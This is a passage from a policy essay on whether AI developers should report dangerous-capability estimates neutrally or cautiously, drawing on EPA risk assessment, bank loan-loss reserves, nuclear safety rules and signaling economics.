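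The analogy is imperfect because warranty claims correct an overstated reserve, whereas an overstated capability may never be corrected. The developer could retest the old model with better methods if it chose to. This difference also weakens the boards' argument a little, because a developer that overstates one model's danger doesn't have to understate the next one's.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

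An estimate of danger usually combines several uncertain quantities, and leaning modestly toward the worst case in each can produce an extreme result. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), made this argument about how American agencies estimated cancer risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk from a chemical by repeatedly choosing the more alarming option. Its analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For some estimates, they imagined a person who never left the most polluted spot from birth to death. They counted harmless tumors in laboratory animals along with malignant ones and used the most sensitive strain of animal. They also converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which alone multiplied the estimate by about 13.

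An analyst could defend most of these choices individually. But if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the answer is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which experts tried only two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

Analysts can calculate the effect more exactly if they know how uncertain each factor is. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, outlined how to do this for a product of lognormal factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation σ. A cautious analyst sets every factor at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the median on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the product is then 5 × 1.645σ above its median.

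The logarithm of the true product varies much less than this suggests, because a high value of one factor often comes with a low value of another. Its standard deviation is √5 × σ, or about 2.24σ. The analyst's answer is therefore this many standard deviations above the middle:

(5 × 1.645σ) / (√5 × σ) = 1.645 × √5 ≈ 3.68

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying five independent factors, each lognormal with the same σ, and sets every factor at its 95th percentile. The product is then close to its 99.99th percentile. The analyst meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance that the true risk was higher, but the chance is now about 1 in 8,500. The σ cancels out, so this happens however uncertain the factors are. To get the product at its 95th percentile, the analyst would have to set each factor at only about its 77th.

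A biological attack also involves a chain of steps, perhaps planning, obtaining materials, producing the agent, preparing it for use, and releasing it. Suppose a developer's middle estimate is that its model makes an attacker 1.5 times as likely to complete each step, given success at the earlier ones, and that the 95th percentile for each step is 3. Multiplying the five middle estimates gives an overall uplift of about 7.6, while multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 243. If the steps are independent, the real 95th percentile for the whole chain is only about 36, so the cautious report overstates it by a factor of nearly seven. An uplift of 243 may also be impossible, because if an attacker without the model already completes one of the steps half the time, no model can triple that rate.

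However, the steps are probably not independent. The same model helps with all five, and testers who failed to draw out its full ability at one step may well have failed at the others. If every pair of logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the product of the five 95th percentiles would be at about the 98th percentile. If the uncertainties moved together perfectly, the product would be at the 95th, so there would be no compounding. The danger of compounding is therefore greatest when the uncertainties have different causes, such as the model's knowledge, the attacker's skill and the chance that the police intervene.

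Margins can also multiply when the people who test a model, interpret its score, classify it and write the summary each add their own. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that most officials knew that cancer estimates were upper bounds, but far fewer knew how many "upward twists" had gone into them.

An agency can even end up more cautious than it intended. The EPA decided that after it cleaned up a toxic waste site, no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. But *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) argues that the agency's instructions to analysts combined so many cautious assumptions that sites had to meet a much stricter standard.

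Overstating risks would matter less if every estimate were too high by the same factor, because officials could still tell which risk was largest. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two chemicals, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous. If analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. Officials then focus on the wrong chemical, and if they ban B, people may switch to A and more of them may get cancer.

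Something like this nearly happened with gasoline. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline, a change it thought might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk cautiously, by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times as much as the public. But its lead estimate covered only harms documented near everyday levels, and it counted deaths only among white men aged 40 to 59. The lead rule survived partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was small, at fewer than four cancers a year from service stations.

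AI developers face similar comparisons when they divide their testers and safeguards between biology and cyberattacks. If they report upper bounds for both, they will exaggerate more where they have less evidence, which is probably in biology, because results there come more slowly. The danger they understand less would then look larger even if it wasn't.

### What a cautious estimate leaves out

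Defenders of cautious risk assessment reply that analysts also leave out hazards. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989), points out that standard methods often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower. They also treated people as equally susceptible to cancer, like inbred laboratory rats. A margin on the factors analysts did count might make up for the ones they missed. Finkel cites a comparison of animal-based predictions with cancer rates in people, which found that the cautious methods were about right on average. Such a comparison is possible for only about two dozen substances, but it is better evidence than either side has for AI, where nobody can check predicted attacks against a record of real ones.

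The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), an appendix that one member of an expert committee wrote on behalf of several, argues that undiscovered factors, such as unsuspected routes of exposure, seem more likely to add to a risk than to reduce it. It concedes that such factors could also reduce the risk.

Developers surely leave hazards out too, because they can't test every way of misusing a model, and attackers may combine it with tools that the testers didn't have. If a developer knows roughly how large such a gap is, it can correct its best estimate, as it would for weak elicitation. If it doesn't know of the gap, adding a margin to its other results would help little. Inflating a biology score doesn't warn anyone about an untested kind of cyberattack, and the developer would have to guess how large to make the margin.

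Finkel has a better argument about what "best estimate" means. Many risks are skewed, with a few very high values that pull the average far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per liter, though only about 20% of homes were above that level. An analyst who reported the level in a typical home would badly understate the total harm. The National Academies appendix shows that the average of a lognormal quantity can reach or pass the 95th percentile when σ is above about 3.3, meaning one standard deviation is a factor of about 27. With uncertainty that wide, multiplying several 95th percentiles gives a number below the true average, so the calculation about compounding no longer shows that the estimate is too cautious.

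This is a good reason for a developer not to report only the middle or most likely value, but it doesn't justify leaning toward the worst case, because the average already gives the high values their proper weight. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves recommend the average. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average is about 2 in 100,000, which is almost twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the cautious one. In the chain of five steps, where each factor is uncertain by much less than a factor of 27, the average is about 12, compared with a middle value of 7.6 and a cautious figure of 243.

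Calculating an average requires probabilities, but Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that nobody could judge these objectively at several important steps in a cancer assessment. They say agencies would have to ask a number of experts for their opinions. Finkel adds that best estimates contain hidden value judgments of their own and that analysts who use them can still rank risks in the wrong order. But Finkel's remedy is to publish the whole range of possible values with their probabilities instead of a single number, which is close to what a neutral report does. The two sides of the cancer debate disagreed about how cautious regulators should be, but they largely agreed that regulators should see the uncertainty.

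The National Academies appendix defends caution with the example of a traveler going to the airport. Being ten minutes late is much worse than being ten minutes early, so a sensible traveler allows for a long line at the ticket counter. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue the opposite, using fire insurance as their example. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because a fire would be so bad for them, even if they don't believe their house is likely to burn down.

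## The case for a neutral report and a cautious decision rule

The third position is that AI developers can be cautious without exaggerating risks, just as a homeowner can insure against fire without overstating the chance of one. A developer would publish its best estimate, the uncertainty around it, and a cautious rule for acting on both. For example, it might add safeguards whenever the chance that a model exceeds a capability threshold is above 5%.

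People who hold this position agree that missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm, and they use that difference to set the cutoff for action. Like the international accounting board, which rejected a systematic lean in 2018, they think the estimate itself should be neutral.

### Two readers of one report

In the invented trial with 120 novices, the model had a 19% chance of exceeding the threshold. Suppose two readers must act on that result. The developer's safety team is deciding whether to add safeguards. It thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, so by the cutoff formula it acts when the chance is above 4.8%. A health agency is deciding whether to move money from flu vaccines to defenses against AI-assisted attacks. It thinks moving the money needlessly is as bad as wrongly leaving it in vaccines, so its cutoff is 50%.

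If the developer reports 19%, the safety team adds the safeguards, the agency leaves its budget unchanged, and each makes the right decision by its own values.

Now suppose the developer publishes only the 90th percentile, an uplift of 3.6, and both readers take it for the best estimate. They would then put the chance of crossing the threshold at 66%. The safety team's decision would not change, but the agency would move the money even though the real chance is far below its cutoff. If either mistake counts as a loss of one unit for the agency, its expected loss would rise from 0.19 to 0.81.

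The same lean distorts every later decision. It raises each estimate by 1.28 standard errors, so both readers act at a much lower chance than they meant to:

| Reader | Cutoff the reader chose | Real chance at which the reader acts on a leaning report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 4.8% | 0.16% |
| Health agency | 50% | 10% |

Even the cautious reader is worse off here, because the safety team now pays for safeguards on models that have about a 1 in 600 chance of being over the threshold.

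A developer can also express its cutoff as a margin on the test result. In a trial of this size, the chance that the true value exceeds the threshold of 3 rises above 4.8% once the best estimate reaches about 1.4. The developer could therefore announce in advance that it will add safeguards at an estimate of 1.4, making the margin below 3 visible to everyone. With 480 novices and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the trigger would rise to just over 2. The best estimate of 2 would then fall just below the trigger, with a 4% chance that the true value exceeds the threshold. The developer could leave the safeguards off without changing its estimate or its attitude to risk, which gives it a reason to pay for the larger trial.

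### SunTrust's reserves

The closest accounting precedent is a dispute over a loan-loss reserve, the amount a bank subtracts from the stated value of its loans to allow for borrowers who won't repay. Like a warranty reserve, a loan-loss reserve comes out of profit.

In 1998 SunTrust Banks wanted to buy a rival, Crestar Financial, for about $7.5 billion. SunTrust's shareholders could not vote on the deal until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what public companies tell investors, approved the paperwork. American Banker's *SunTrust Yields In Tug-of-War With SEC Over Loss Reserves* reports that the SEC withheld approval for several weeks because it objected to the size of the bank's reserve. The SEC was campaigning against earnings management, in which companies use oversized reserves and other methods to shift profit from one year to another, as in the appliance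 example.

SunTrust gave in on November 13 and cut its recorded loan-loss expenses by $25 million for 1994, $35 million for 1995 and $40 million for 1996. Its reserve fell by 13%, from $766 million to $666 million, and its after-tax profit for the three years rose by $61 million. The bank's chief financial officer, John Spiegel, insisted that it had followed the rules all along. At the end of September its reserve was 1.79% of its loans, close to the industry average of 1.82%. But Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, argued that a well-managed bank with almost no bad loans probably needs a smaller reserve than others.

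Bank regulators were alarmed, because their job is to keep banks from failing and they had been urging banks to prepare for a downturn. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote to the SEC the same day. American Banker's *OCC and Fed Join Forces To Curb SEC Campaign* reports that they urged "extreme caution" before the SEC forced any bank to cut its reserves. They wrote that world markets were deteriorating and that bankers had always found it hard to judge how much they would need in a recession. They wanted the SEC to step in only when a bank's main purpose was to manage its earnings. Richard Whiting, a lawyer for a banking association, said in American Banker that "the SEC wants disclosure and the banking agencies want safety and soundness."

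The agencies then issued joint letters telling banks to keep reserves that were "prudent, conservative, but not excessive", which each side could interpret in its own favor. Journal of Accountancy's *Washington Furor Over Loan Loss Reserves* (1999) reports that in June 1999 Allen Sanborn, who led a banking association, told a House subcommittee that the country was in "the ninth year of a seven year economic cycle" and that this was a terrible time to question reserves. Harvey Goldschmid, the SEC's general counsel, replied that excessive reserves make it harder for investors to see trouble coming. The SEC preferred that banks worried about the economy raise more capital.

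### Keeping the cushion outside the estimate

Goldschmid's answer is the third position applied to banks. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid everyone it owes, and this capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If the reserve covers the losses a bank expects, capital can cover the rest.

Take an invented bank that has lent $1,000 million and owes its depositors $900 million. It expects to lose $15 million on its loans.

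| Choice | Reserve | Capital | Losses the bank can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve at best estimate | $15 million | $85 million | $100 million |
| Padded reserve | $25 million | $75 million | $100 million |
| Best estimate, with $10 million more from shareholders | $15 million | $95 million | $110 million |

Padding a bank's loan-loss reserve makes the bank look more careful, but doesn't by itself allow it to absorb more losses. Wall and Koch (2000), in *Bank Loan-Loss Accounting*, explain that a larger reserve protects a bank only indirectly, for example by limiting the dividends it can pay or by pushing it to raise capital. Similarly, raising a model's published uplift from 2 to 3.6 makes the model safer only if it leads someone to add safeguards.

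Wall and Koch also point out that bank regulators can inspect a bank's confidential records and order it to hold a larger cushion. Investors can do neither, so American accounting principles put investors' needs first. But the separation was never complete, because capital rules counted part of the reserve as secondary capital.

What happened to other banks is a warning, though. Balla and Rose (2011), in *Loan Loss Reserves, Accounting Constraints, and Bank Ownership Structure*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, studied 13,317 American banks from 1992 to mid-2007. They used privately held banks as a comparison group because the SEC oversees only publicly held ones. Allowing for differences in bad loans, bank size, economic growth and other factors, public banks' reserves fell relative to private banks' after the SunTrust decision by about 0.05% of assets, or 6% of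 the median reserve. Over only the two years on either side of the decision, the fall was 4.4%. The amounts that public banks added to their reserves each quarter fell much further, by about 41% of the median.

A fall of 0.05% of assets is modest, about $5 million for a bank with $10 billion. But Balla and Rose think that public banks would probably have entered the 2007–2009 financial crisis with substantially higher reserves if they had not cut back. They did not test whether banks raised capital to compensate. The SEC could make a bank shrink its reserve, but demanding more capital was up to the bank regulators. If AI developers stopped leaning toward the worst case in their reports and nobody required wider margins in their decisions, total caution could fall in the same way.

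The study also shows why outsiders may distrust caution inside an estimate. Banks tended to add more to their reserves when their earnings were high. They may have been saving for a recession or making their profits look smoother. The figures look the same either way, so outsiders cannot use them to tell an honest banker from a manipulative one. After the SunTrust decision, the link between earnings and reserves weakened by about 45%, mostly among private banks, but Balla and Rose could not tell which of the two practices had declined.

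The precedent is imperfect because the rules of the time let a bank record a loss only after some event had made it probable, so the SEC was not really defending a best estimate of future losses. According to Wall and Koch, the SEC told lenders to leave losses from the year-2000 computer bug out of their 1999 reserves because the event would occur the following year. A developer that followed this rule would ignore improvements in attackers' tools that it expected within months. The bank regulators were partly asking for a more complete estimate, which a neutral report should provide.

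### Best estimates in nuclear safety

American nuclear regulators had separated estimates from margins ten years earlier. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system must cool the core before the fuel overheats. Plant operators have to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay within fixed limits, including a peak temperature of 2,200°F and 17% oxidation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require cautious assumptions for this calculation, listed in Appendix K of its rules. One was that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument errors (NRC, 1999).

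The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) allowed operators to calculate what would realistically happen in an accident instead of using Appendix K's methods, as long as they also analyzed the uncertainty. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, which had long favored best estimates, called this "a major step forward". The temperature and oxidation limits did not change. Anyone checking the new kind of calculation could see the expected temperature, how wrong it might be, and how far it was from the limit, whereas Appendix K had mixed caution into the calculation itself.

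NRC staff recommended this change after extensive research by industry and by American and foreign scientists had shown that the old restrictions were too stringent. Nobody has studied AI misuse in comparable depth, so someone could fairly argue that capability testing still needs conservative rules like those in Appendix K. Operators could also keep the old method, and the NRC (1999) reported that most evaluations still used it eleven years later.

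But Appendix K was much more open than a typical conservative report. The rule stated the extra 2% of power, so engineers could argue about it. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let operators use a smaller margin or keep the old one. A developer could likewise state the size of each cautious assumption, such as "we assume that attackers will get 25% more from the model than our testers did", so that readers who disagreed could remove it.

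### Margins in AI safety policies

Some AI safety policies already work partly in this way. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" to alert the company when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before their next full assessment. The company calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer", and says it may widen this buffer or test more often if progress speeds up.

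Google DeepMind wants some "conservatism" in its tests too, because attackers may work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. It makes a partial exception for automated AI research, where it doubts that anyone would put in much more effort than it does and can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, separates the two steps more formally. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer first estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to allow for several things:

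- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong before
- attackers may get around the safeguards

The developer must describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also lists incentives that "encourage an unbiased assessment" as a sign of a healthy company. The drafters apparently wanted neutral estimates and cautious decisions. A developer that has already raised its estimate to correct for weak elicitation should not count the same weakness again in its margin.

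The code also doesn't require precise numbers. The margin has to be "appropriate", and the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". A health agency with a cutoff of 50% can't tell whether "moderate" is above or below it. The agency may not see much more than that, because the full report goes to the AI Office. The public gets a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

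Company policies are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median score was 18%. None of the twelve developers stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell how high a probability of such harm the company would tolerate. The developers also set no measurable standards for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how cautious these policies are.

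### Objections

One worry is that executives will reduce the margin in private. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This may be sensible when the original threshold was a poor guess, but it also lets the company shrink the margin as soon as it becomes inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's policy, concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

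However, executives can shrink a margin inside an estimate even more easily, because nobody outside the company knows how large it was. The better remedy is to publish the margin in advance and explain any change, as the NRC did with its power assumption. The law could help, because California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them, as METR notes, and Stelling and colleagues put the fines at up to $1 million per violation. A court could more easily tell whether a developer had broken a rule to act at 5% than a rule to act "as appropriate".

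A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards might lower its estimate from 6% to 4% to get under a fixed cutoff, and publishing the cutoff does not prevent this. The third position therefore needs someone outside the company to check the estimate, or a rule that the developer must have stronger evidence to report a chance below the cutoff.

Another difficulty is that few developers could defend a figure like 19%, which came from one small trial and an assumed bell curve. Real classifications also rest on subjective judgment, as Anthropic's did for automated AI research.

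But readers often need to know only whether the probability is above or below their cutoff. If the developer could only narrow it to between 10% and 35%, the safety team would still add safeguards and the health agency would still leave its budget unchanged. A range of 2% to 60% would settle neither decision, but it would show both readers that they needed better evidence. A developer that writes "we cannot rule it out" is also relying on a rough probability, but doesn't report it.

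The hardest objection to answer is that many people will read only the headline. Wall and Koch cite psychological research suggesting that people judge information against simple thresholds, such as whether a company made a profit or beat last year's result. Someone who hears that a model's uplift is 2 and the threshold is 3 will probably conclude that the model is safe. Even professionals can react this way. One analyst called the SunTrust settlement a "travesty" and another called the SEC's campaign "insanity", although cutting the reserve did not change how many of the bank's borrowers would repay.

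A developer can reduce this problem by leading with its decision: "We are adding our strongest safeguards because there is about a one in five chance that this model exceeds our threshold." This warns a hurried reader while still giving the health agency the probability. It works less well when the developer decides not to add safeguards, or when a journalist has room for only one figure. The argument for publishing a high percentile still has some force for a reader who will see a single number and act on it.

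## Whether readers can recover the estimate from a cautious report

A high published figure would do little harm if readers knew how much margin the developer had added, because they could subtract it to recover the developer's best estimate. If they don't know the margin, they can estimate the result less precisely, much as if the trial had been smaller. A yes-or-no label loses even more information, because it can put a model with a 6% chance of being over a capability threshold in the same class as one with a 90% chance.

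### A margin that readers can subtract

In the invented trial with 120 novices, the best estimate of the uplift was 2 and the 90th percentile was about 3.6. If the developer publishes 3.63, states that this is the 90th percentile, and gives the standard error of 0.465, a reader can undo the lean in one line:

3.63 / e^(1.28 × 0.465) ≈ 2

The reader can then also work out the 19% chance that the model exceeds the threshold of 3.

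Readers need the standard error as well as the percentile to recover the best estimate. A much larger trial with a best estimate exactly at the threshold of 3 could also have a 90th percentile of 3.6, but its chance of exceeding the threshold would be 50%. A flat margin, such as a stated 25% allowance for better-equipped attackers, is easier to remove because readers only have to divide by 1.25.

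### A margin of unknown size

Now suppose the developer publishes 3.63 as "a cautious figure" and gives the standard error, but not the percentile. Readers have to guess:

| Reader's guess about the figure | Implied best estimate | Implied chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the best estimate | 3.63 | 66% |
| It is the 90th percentile | 2.00 | 19% |
| It is the 95th percentile | 1.69 | 11% |

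A health agency that acts at 50% would move its budget on the first guess and leave it alone on the other two.

Readers who have followed a developer for years might know its average margin and subtract that, but they still wouldn't know how far the margin in a particular report was from the average. If the margin varies independently of the test result, with a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, the readers' total uncertainty is √(0.465² + s²). When s is also 0.465, so that readers typically misjudge the margin by a factor of about 1.6, the variance doubles, as it would if the trial had 60 volunteers instead of 120.

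Accounting theorists reached a similar conclusion about company earnings. Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) summarizes a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors don't know what a manager is trying to achieve, so they can't fully adjust for the bias in the manager's report. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues describe the result as managers adding noise to their reports. AI developers' aims are also hard to observe, and because a developer can gain from looking either safe or capable, readers may not know whether to adjust its figures up or down.

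### Microsoft's undisclosed reserves

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), Microsoft kept between about $200 million and $900 million in unsupported and undisclosed reserves during its 1995 to 1998 financial years, so investors could not see this margin in its accounts.

Controllers in Microsoft's operating units used formulas and documented analysis to estimate how much to set aside for costs such as obsolete stock. Senior finance staff then often added more without comparable analysis. In its records, Microsoft described the additions as "based, in part, on judgment regarding the likelihood of future business events." It also exempted them from its rule that staff must check every account against supporting documents each quarter.

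At the end of June 1997, Microsoft's reserves for obsolete stock were so large that its books gave its inventory a negative value. In the first three quarters of a year, the company typically reported its whole marketing budget as spent, even though its recorded costs were lower, and put the difference in a reserve. It released the reserve into income at the end of the year. This practice made marketing look like a steady share of revenue.

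Each addition was cautious when Microsoft made it. The SEC still found that the company had reported too little income in some quarters and too much in others. When it announced the case, the SEC (2002) stressed that it would act against material inaccuracies "even in the absence of fraud charges." Without admitting or denying the findings, Microsoft agreed to an order to stop the violations.

A hidden cushion is therefore a misstatement even when it leans toward bad news and nobody has proved an intent to deceive. Unlike Microsoft's investors, SunTrust's could at least see how large the reserve was. The SEC was enforcing accounting rules that don't apply to system cards, but an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its testers might estimate that a model doubles novices' success and document how they reached that figure. Its executives might then describe the danger as greater,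 to be safe, without recording by how much or why. After a year or two, the company itself might be unable to separate the estimate from the cushion. Similarly, Microsoft had no analysis to support its reserve for closing factories, and could not establish whether it covered past losses or possible future ones.

### One class for 6% and 90%

If a developer flags every model with more than a 5% chance of being over a threshold, a reader who sees only the flag can't work out whether the estimate was 6% or 90%, even if the rule is clear.

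The developer could publish the probability along with the flag. Whether readers should believe that probability is a standard problem in the economics of communication. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two groups of models. In one group, the sender can withhold information but not lie. The other follows Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the sender can send any message at no cost.

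Sobel and Crawford showed that when a sender and a receiver want different things, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Readers choose a level of precaution from 0 to 100 and want it to equal the percentage chance that an AI model is over the threshold. The developer wants them to choose a level 10 points higher. Before the report, every percentage is equally likely. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level it wants.

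If readers believed exact figures, a developer whose estimate was 40% would publish 50%. Once readers learned to subtract 10 points, it would publish 60%, and readers would soon learn nothing from exact figures. The most detailed messages that readers can trust are "below 30%" and "above 30%". Readers respond with the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A developer whose estimate is exactly 30% wants a precaution level of 40, which is 25 points from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with lower estimates prefer the response of 15, and those with higher estimates prefer 65.

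If the two sides' preferences differ by only 2 points, five ranges are possible, but if they differ by 25 points or more, readers learn nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally, under some further assumptions, that readers do better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

This hurts the developer too. In the example with a 10-point gap, its average loss is about four times what it would be if it could commit to publishing the true figure. A developer that wants the public to be more careful may therefore do better by committing to neutral reports, even though readers will then be a little less careful than it would like.

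### A hundred models

The effect of a cautious label is easiest to see across many models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A cautious developer flags all 10, along with 45 of the 90 safe ones. A neutral developer flags 8 of the dangerous models and 5 of the safe ones.

| | Cautious label | Neutral label |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 55 | 13 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 18% | 62% |
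| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 0% | 2.3% |

Caution makes a "safe" label more reliable and a "dangerous" label less reliable. Whether a reader is better off with cautious or neutral labels depends on how bad a missed dangerous model would be for them. With cautious labels, a safety team that guards every flagged model guards 45 models needlessly and misses no dangerous ones. With neutral labels, it guards 5 needlessly and misses 2 dangerous ones. If a miss is 20 times as bad as guarding a model needlessly, the total loss is 45 units either way. A team that thinks misses are worse than that should prefer cautious labels.

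The cautious label doesn't help the health agency. The agency acts only when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 50%, and a flagged model has an 18% chance, so it never acts and misses all 10 dangerous models. With the neutral label, it would act 13 times and make 7 mistakes, counting false alarms and misses equally.

A three-grade label would serve both readers. If the cautious flags include all the neutral ones, the developer could call 13 models "probably dangerous" (62%), 42 "possibly dangerous" (4.8%) and 45 "clear" (0%). The agency would act on the first group, and the safety team could decide for itself about the second.

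These percentages also depend on how many models are dangerous to begin with. If 30 of the 100 were dangerous and the cautious developer still flagged all of them and half of the rest, 46% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Nobody knows the true share for AI models, so readers can't calculate how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, even if they know the developer's error rates.

Many readers would not try to recover the estimate. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, ran an experiment on how people value warnings. Neither attitudes to risk nor skill at updating beliefs fully explained the subjects' choices. The choices best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and missed dangers alike. A reader who counted errors this way would find 45 from the cautious label and 7 from the neutral one, and would think the cautious developer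 incompetent.

### What lenders do

Accounting researchers have studied the same tradeoff in loans. A loan contract often includes a covenant, a condition such as a minimum level of profit. If the borrower's accounts show a breach, the lender can step in. Conservative accounts trigger covenants earlier, and Watts's theory of accounting conservatism relies partly on the idea that this benefits lenders.

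In *Accounting Conservatism and the Efficiency of Debt Contracts* (2009), Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues modeled how conservatism affects the information in good and bad reports and concluded that it makes debt contracts less efficient, contrary to what Watts had suggested. Christian Laux and Volker Laux explain why in *How Managers’ Ability to Gather Information Can Affect the Value of Conservative Accounting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). Conservative reporting makes an early warning more likely but less precise. When a project is probably worth continuing, the expected cost of false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching failures, so conservative accounting makes the company less valuable.

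Laux and Laux also give a good defense of conservatism. A manager will look for evidence to refute a false alarm but has no reason to question a falsely good report. Errors therefore tend to get corrected only when they are false alarms, which makes it safer to err toward alarm. Among the 100 models, if further tests cleared 40 of the 45 safe models that the cautious developer had flagged, 67% of the models still flagged would be dangerous, and no dangerous model would have been missed.

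Developers have a similar motive to test a flagged model again, since a better result could save them the cost of safeguards. But the manager in the loan model has to convince a lender, while a developer that only has to convince itself might clear some of the dangerous models too.

The 2009 result also depends on assuming that both sides have the same information and that the borrower can't alter the project after taking the loan, as Lu, Sapra and Venugopalan (2018) note in *Covenant Tightness and Conservatism*. They find that conservatism is more likely to add value when borrowers can secretly take more risk. Sapra and Venugopalan also co-wrote the 2009 paper, so this is a serious qualification. AI developers know far more about their models than readers do, so their situation is probably closer to the one in the 2018 paper.

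The terms lenders write into contracts are more telling. Vashishtha and Weber (2019), in *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts*, examined the earnings figures that companies and lenders use to check covenants. These figures did not reflect losses sooner than gains, and they predicted cash flows better than earnings under the standard accounting rules did. The covenants themselves are often strict, and Lu and colleagues cite two studies in which lenders waived about half of all breaches. Lenders have money at stake and lose more from bad news than they gain from good, yet they seem to want what the third position recommends, a fairly neutral figure with a strict threshold.

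Leaning toward the worst case can preserve information in one situation, when a single figure combines several results. *Conservatism and Aggregation* (Beyer, 2012) compares two ways to value a company's assets. If one asset has gained $10 million and another has lost $10 million, a report at current market value shows no change, while a conservative report shows only the loss. Similarly, if a developer averaged its biology and cyber results, a reassuring result in one could hide an alarming result in the other. Reporting the worse result would avoid this, though reporting both would be better still.

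### When readers should suspect an omission

Outside testers and later users can check some of developers' claims, which limits what developers can publish. Their position is closer to models in which the sender can hide facts but not invent them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman in this position and found that he ends up revealing everything relevant.

To see why, suppose five developers have models that range from harmless to very dangerous, and all of them want to look safe. The developer of the harmless model publishes its results. Readers then know that anyone who stays silent has a more dangerous model, so the developer of the second-safest model does better to publish too. The same reasoning applies to the third and the fourth, so readers can infer that the one developer still silent has the most dangerous model. Readers get the truth by assuming the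 worst about whatever a developer leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

However, readers can recover the estimate only if they know which way the developer wants to push them. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that the product barely meets it, since a salesman with a much better product would have given the figure. Similarly, readers should take "more than a 5% chance" to mean barely more than 5% if they know that the developer wants to sound alarming, but close to certainty if they know that it wants to look safe. Developers have reasons to want both, so skeptical readers can't settle on either interpretation.

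Readers must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom notes that the result assumes buyers can detect concealment. The result also changes if buyers can absorb only a few facts, because the salesman then picks the most flattering ones. Both problems arise with a 200-page system card. A reader who doesn't know what a complete account of a biology test contains won't notice if something is left out.

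### What system cards let readers reconstruct

A reporting checklist makes such gaps visible. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report can meet the minimum or earn full credit on each criterion.

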